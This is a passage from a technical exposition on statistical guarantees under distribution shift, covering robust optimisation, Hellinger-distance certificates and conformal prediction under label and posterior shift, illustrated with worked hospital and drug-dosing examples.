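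Suppose the true coefficient of age is 2 in the source and a new treatment lowers it to 1 in the target. Every good fit to a large source sample has a coefficient close to 2, so no rule for choosing among those fits can return 1. The Bayesian average does particularly badly here. Its predictions at least remain uncertain for the drug that nobody took, but 10,000 source cases give the age coefficient a posterior standard deviation of about 0.01 around the wrong value.

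Aaronson and colleagues also prove a bound that allows the source and target labels to follow different rules. If the relevant inputs have the same distribution in both, the target error is at most

opt + λ + ε

where opt is the lowest source error in the class, λ is, as in Ben-David's bound, the lowest sum of source and target errors for any one rule, and ε is the sampling error. In the example of the new diagnostic guideline, opt is 10% and λ is 29%, so the bound is 39% plus sampling error, while the best source rule's actual target error is 19%.

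An analyst could instead assume that the change from β* to β_T is simple, for instance that only one coefficient has changed. But source labels contain no information about the change, so if they are the only labels, the simplest assumption is always that nothing has changed. The assumption of a simple change becomes useful with a few target labels. In the earlier regression with ten inputs, fitting all the coefficients to 100 target labels alone gave an excess risk of about 0.05. If the analyst knows the source coefficients and which one has changed, refitting only that coefficient reduces the excess risk to about 0.005.

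## Guarantees when the target is only partly known

An analyst without target labels may also lack assumptions strong enough to identify a single target distribution. Partial identification considers the set of all target distributions consistent with the data and the credible assumptions. The analyst can then report the range of a model's risk over that set, or choose the model with the lowest worst-case risk over it.

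### Two ranges that are easy to check

In the hospital example, the rule that follows the shadow misclassifies 10% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Label shift leaves both rates unchanged. If a share π of target patients is ill, the total error is 0.1π + 0.2(1 − π), which lies between 0.1 and 0.2 for every π. Computing this range requires no target data, and outside knowledge can narrow it. If health statistics show that between 60% and 90% of the patients are ill, the error is between 0.11 and 0.14.

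A similar range exists for posterior shift. If P(Y=1|X) changes by at most e at each input and the distribution of inputs stays the same, the total error of a fixed binary classifier also changes by at most e. This is because its chance of error at each input is either P(Y=1|X) or 1 − P(Y=1|X), and both change by at most e.

Averaging the change over the inputs gives a tighter limit. In the earlier example, the new guideline raised the chance of a diagnosis by 33 percentage points for the 27% of patients with a shadow and left it unchanged for the rest. The rule that calls everybody healthy had an error of 10% before the change. With e = 1/3, the limit on its new error is 43%. The average change is 0.27 × 1/3 = 0.09, which lowers the limit to 19%, and this equals the rule's actual error under the new guideline.

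If the inputs have shifted too, the range is centred on the covariate-shift estimate. That estimate was 0.165 in the hospital where 76% of scans showed a shadow, so e = 0.05 gives a range from 0.115 to 0.215. To include the label-shift explanation of the same scans, e must be at least 0.22, which gives a range from 0 to 0.39.

### Guarding against the worst target

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model that minimises

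max over Q in U of the model's risk on Q

where U, the uncertainty set, is a collection of distributions around the source. If U contains every label shift in the hospital example, the shadow rule has a worst error of 20%. A slightly better rule calls patients with a shadow ill ten times out of eleven, at random, and everybody else healthy. It misclassifies 2/11 of each class, so its error is 18.2% whatever the prevalence, and no other rule based on the scan has a lower worst error.

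This protection can raise the error on some targets. If 80% of the patients are ill, the randomised rule is still wrong 18.2% of the time, compared with 12% for the plain shadow rule. If U contains only shares of ill patients between 60% and 90%, the plain rule is the robust choice, with a worst error of 14%.

Analysts often let U contain every distribution within a distance ρ of the source. With total variation distance, the worst-case error is the source error plus ρ, up to a maximum of 1, because a distribution in U can change the labels of cases the model gets right, up to a share ρ of all cases. For the shadow rule in the hospital where half the patients are ill, ρ = 0.35 gives a bound of 50%, which tossing a coin also guarantees.

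Wasserstein distance instead measures how far cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. A set based on it can include inputs that never occurred in the source, but the bounds usually require a limit on how fast the loss changes with the input. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses verification software to establish such a limit for the model, and assumes covariate shift. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an asymptotic guarantee that does not require a bounded loss or a limit on how fast the loss changes.

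The radius ρ is the hardest part to justify. Sampling theory shows how far a finite sample is likely to be from the distribution that produced it, but not how far next year's patients will be from this year's. The analyst has to estimate that second distance from past shifts or knowledge of the subject.

### Certificates based on Hellinger distance

A certificate is a proven upper limit on a given model's risk for every target within a stated distance. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derived one that works for any model and any bounded loss. It uses only the mean and variance of the loss on the source. For a classifier with source error ε and a target within Hellinger distance ρ,

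target error ≤ ε + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε)

provided that ρ² is at most 1 − √ε. Under label shift, the distance depends only on the source class shares p_k and the target shares q_k:

H = √(½ Σ_k (√p_k − √q_k)²)

If the share of ill patients rises from 50% to 80%, H is about 0.23. The shadow rule has a source error of 15%, and the certificate guarantees a target error of at most 43%. The actual target error is 12%, and no label shift can raise it above 20%.

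The formula is tight, because some distribution at that distance does produce an error of 43%, by making every kind of mistake 2.9 times as common. As Weber and colleagues point out, the gap arises because the certificate covers every type of shift of that size. The gap is much smaller in the guideline example, where H is 0.12. The certificate limits the error of calling everybody healthy to 23%, and the actual error is 19%.

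Unlabelled data can give a lower bound on H, but an upper bound requires a further assumption. For example, when the share of scans with a shadow rises from 55% to 76%, the distance between the two input distributions is 0.16. H is also 0.16 under covariate shift, but it is 0.23 under label shift, and a change in the labelling rule could make it larger still.

Weber and colleagues obtained the first informative certificates of this kind for a large network on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they generated 100,000 random label shifts on a set of small photographs and a set of reviews, the actual errors stayed within the bounds, with a clear gap between the two. On synthetic data, the bounds were considerably tighter than two Wasserstein certificates, which became looser as the networks grew.

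*C-RAG* (2024) applies the same bound to language models that look up documents before answering. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a much tighter bound for a family of recurrent networks, which process sequences. It also notes that the Hellinger bound is valid only for small shifts. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) certifies performance across a population of sites that keep their data private. In the limit of many sites and large samples, its bounds cannot be tightened, because some shift reduces performance by exactly as much as they allow. All these bounds require a limit on the size of the shift.

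### When the worst-case risk is itself uncertain

Robust optimisation assumes that the analyst can compute the worst risk in U. Sometimes the source data leave even that undetermined. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem in a linear model:

X = A + η, Y = β*ᵀX + ξ

Only the distribution of A changes between environments. The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated, so a change in A can alter P(Y|X) as well as P(X).

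For example, let X be the dose of a drug and Y the recovery time, both measured from their averages. Doctors give higher doses to frail patients, who also recover more slowly. In the only training hospital, A is zero, η has variance 1, and regressing recovery time on dose gives a slope of 1 and a residual variance of 1. The slope combines the effect of the drug, β*, with the effect of frailty, and an analyst cannot separate the two using these data. Suppose the analyst knows only that β* is between −2 and 2.

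In another hospital, a different dosing policy changes A, whose mean square is now γ. A model with slope β then has a squared error of

γ(β* − β)² + (1 − β)² + 1

The least favourable β* turns this into γ(2 + |β|)² + (1 − β)² + 1, which the analyst can compute and minimise.

| Size of the new shift, γ | Worst error, ordinary regression (slope 1) | Slope with the lowest worst error | Its worst error |
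|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 37 | 0 | 18 |

Once γ reaches 0.5, the best model does not use the dose. Its worst error still grows as 4γ, compared with 9γ for ordinary regression, and no linear model can do better without further information about β*.

Kostin and colleagues proved the general version for many inputs and several training environments. The data identify β* only along directions in which the training environments differ from one another. If γ measures the shift in new directions, the lowest achievable worst-case risk is at least

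C²γ + a term that does not depend on γ

where C is the largest possible size of the unidentified part of β*. For large enough shifts the bound is exact, and the model that attains it makes no use of the new directions. Without an assumed limit on β*, the worst-case risk can be infinite.

Other robust methods, such as anchor regression, assume that future shifts will have the same directions as past ones. Anchor regression protects against larger versions of the differences between training environments. It is optimal when that assumption holds, even if β* is not identifiable. If the shift is in entirely new directions, anchor regression's worst-case risk grows at the same rate as that of ordinary regression. The two methods are identical in the dosing example because there is no past shift to learn from.

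A test on gene-expression data showed a similar pattern. Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on normal cells and cells with one of those three genes disabled, then tested on data that also included cells with a different one of the three disabled. As the share of these newly added cells grew, the existing methods fell further behind the one that allowed for partial identification. The linear model was probably only an approximation here, which makes the result encouraging but also means that the optimality theorem does not apply.

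### Prediction sets and exchangeability

Conformal prediction scores each possible label for an input, giving higher scores to less plausible labels. It sets a threshold using the scores of the true labels in a set of calibration cases. The prediction set for a new case then contains every label that scores below the threshold. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score.

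The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The score of the new case's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds however bad the model behind the scores is, although a bad model will produce large sets.

A shift makes some ranks more likely than others. Suppose the true-label scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for healthy patients and between 0 and 2 for ill ones. When half the patients are ill, a threshold of 1.6 covers all the healthy patients and 80% of the ill ones, so overall coverage is 90%. If the share of ill patients rises to 80%, coverage falls to 84%.

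*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) restores coverage by weighting each calibration case by its class ratio, P_T(Y)/P_S(Y), and computing a weighted threshold. Because the new case's label is unknown, the method gives the case the weight of each candidate label as it tests that label. With the true weights, coverage is at least 90% for any sample size. In the example, the correct threshold is 1.75, ignoring sampling error.

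Setting a separate threshold for each class avoids the need for weights. Thresholds of 0.9 for "healthy" and 1.8 for "ill" cover 90% of each group, and therefore 90% of patients under any label shift. This guarantee is also exact for finite samples, but an informative threshold at the 90% level requires at least nine calibration cases in each class. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the prediction sets tend to be larger when the classes overlap, and that splitting the calibration data is a disadvantage when there are many classes.

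### What estimated weights cost

With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage approaches the chosen level as the samples used for estimation grow. Li and colleagues obtain a finite-sample guarantee by using a region of weights that contains the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. They calculate the threshold for every set of weights in the region and take the largest. If the intended coverage is 1 − α, the actual coverage is at least 1 − α − δ, because the conformal method can fail with probability up to α and the region can miss the true weights with probability up to δ.

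In the hospital example, the better classifier gave a range of 0.74 to 0.86 for the proportion of ill patients, and the worse one gave 0.4 to 1. The next table shows the resulting thresholds for the scores above when the true proportion is 0.8.

| What the analyst assumes about the share of ill patients | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shift) | 1.60 | 84.0% |
| 80% (the truth) | 1.75 | 90.0% |
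| 74% to 86% | 1.77 | 90.7% |
| 40% to 100% | 1.80 | 92.0% |

The region should be as small as possible, because a larger one can only enlarge the prediction sets. In Li and colleagues' synthetic tests with 200 or more classes, the older method in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) typically produced weight intervals about 1,900 times as wide as theirs.

Another test used street images, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Even the true class weights gave less than 90% coverage, which suggests that more than the class proportions had changed. The sets based on regions stayed above 90% because their extra width compensated for part of the violation of the label shift assumption. This protection is accidental and shrinks as a larger sample makes the region smaller.

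### A range of shifts for a numerical outcome

The weights for a numerical outcome can be very hard to estimate, so Choi uses a sensitivity analysis instead. The analyst assumes that the weight is proportional to e^(βy) for some β in a chosen range, constructs a prediction set for each β and combines the sets. The method requires no target data once the range is fixed.

Choi tested this on three datasets, creating a shift with β = −1.5 and aiming for 90% coverage. The table gives coverage, with the average width of the sets in brackets.

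| Dataset | No correction | Single estimate of β | Range from −2 to 0 | Range from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility of chemicals | 73.5% (1.58) | 88.9% (2.06) | 92.2% (2.53) | 87.2% (2.00) |
| California house prices | 71.6% (1.77) | 85.7% (2.92) | 90.9% (4.08) | 83.6% (2.30) |
| Superconductor temperatures | 75.4% (1.52) | 89.0% (1.86) | 93.8% (2.21) | 89.2% (1.93) |

The single estimate did almost as well as the wider range on two of the three datasets and gave narrower sets. The narrower range excluded the true β, and coverage fell below 90% on all three datasets. Unlabelled target data do not provide a general rule for choosing the range.

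This practical method leaves out the weight of the outcome being tested, so it does not guarantee 90% coverage even with a correct range. Including that weight gives an exact guarantee but makes the set infinitely wide for any β other than zero. At the 90% level, the exact method accepts every outcome whose weight exceeds a ninth of the total calibration weight. With 1,000 calibration outcomes from a standard normal distribution and β = 1, it accepts every outcome more than about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. The assumed shift makes such outcomes so much more common in the target that the calibration sample cannot rule them out.

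Exact sets can be finite if the outcome has known limits, or if the assumed shifts make extreme outcomes rarer in both directions. In Choi's correction for the practical method, the analyst chooses a range of outcomes, and coverage is at least 90% minus the probability that a target outcome falls outside it. The corrected sets can be much wider, and the analyst has to justify the limit on that probability. When β was known exactly, including the omitted weight raised coverage by 2.5 percentage points for solubility and 6.3 points for house prices.

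### What survives posterior shift

A change in diagnostic criteria usually alters P(X|Y) as well as P(Y|X), so neither class weights nor separate class thresholds guarantee coverage. Guaranteeing coverage without target labels then requires a limit on how much the distribution has changed.

Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, estimate the part of the shift that unlabelled data identify and guard against the worst case for the rest. They weight calibration cases by the input density ratio, assume a limit on the change in P(Y|X) at each input, and raise the threshold to allow for that change. If the limit is 0.05 in total variation distance, 90% coverage requires the weighted 95th percentile of the scores instead of the 90th. At a limit of 0.1, the sets have to include every possible label. The label shift in the hospital example changed the chance of illness by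 0.22 for patients without a shadow, so 90% sets that allowed for it would also have to include every label.

Errors in the estimated density ratio reduce coverage further. With total variation distance, this further coverage loss is at most half the ratio's average absolute error. Ai and Ren also give a version whose coverage loss depends on the product of two estimation errors, so it is small if either error is small. An earlier method by Cauchois and colleagues puts a single limit on the joint shift. This can make the prediction sets unnecessarily large, because the method guards against changes in the inputs that the analyst could have measured.

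Other guarantees limit different kinds of change:

- *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) allows any kind of drift between independent cases. Coverage is at least 1 − 2α minus twice the average total variation distance between past cases and the new one. With α = 0.05 and an average distance of 0.02, that is 86%.
- Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, assume that P(X|Y) moves by a limited Wasserstein distance. They calibrate on the classifier's own guesses for target labels, and the coverage bound worsens with the classifier's source loss and the size of the shift.

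In *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, Wang and Qiao (2025) use some target labels and put no limit on the size of the change. They assume that ordering inputs by their probability of belonging to a given class produces the same order in the source and the target, as in the guideline example. They can then take the ranking from the source model and use both source and target cases to set the threshold. The coverage guarantee comes from weighting the cases by the density ratio within each class, which the theorem assumes is known. The ranking assumption helps keep the prediction sets small.

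Without a credible limit on the shift, unlabelled data cannot provide prediction sets that are both reliable and small. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves this for coverage within each class by constructing two targets with identical inputs. A disease occurs only among typical scans in one target, but also among atypical scans in the other. A method that covers the disease in both targets has to list it for many atypical scans, even in the target where none of those patients has it.

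No limit is needed when target labels are available. The same paper calibrates a separate threshold for each class on labelled target cases. For ten classes, 57 labels per class are enough for informative thresholds that, with 95% confidence, cover 90% of every class at once, whatever has shifted.
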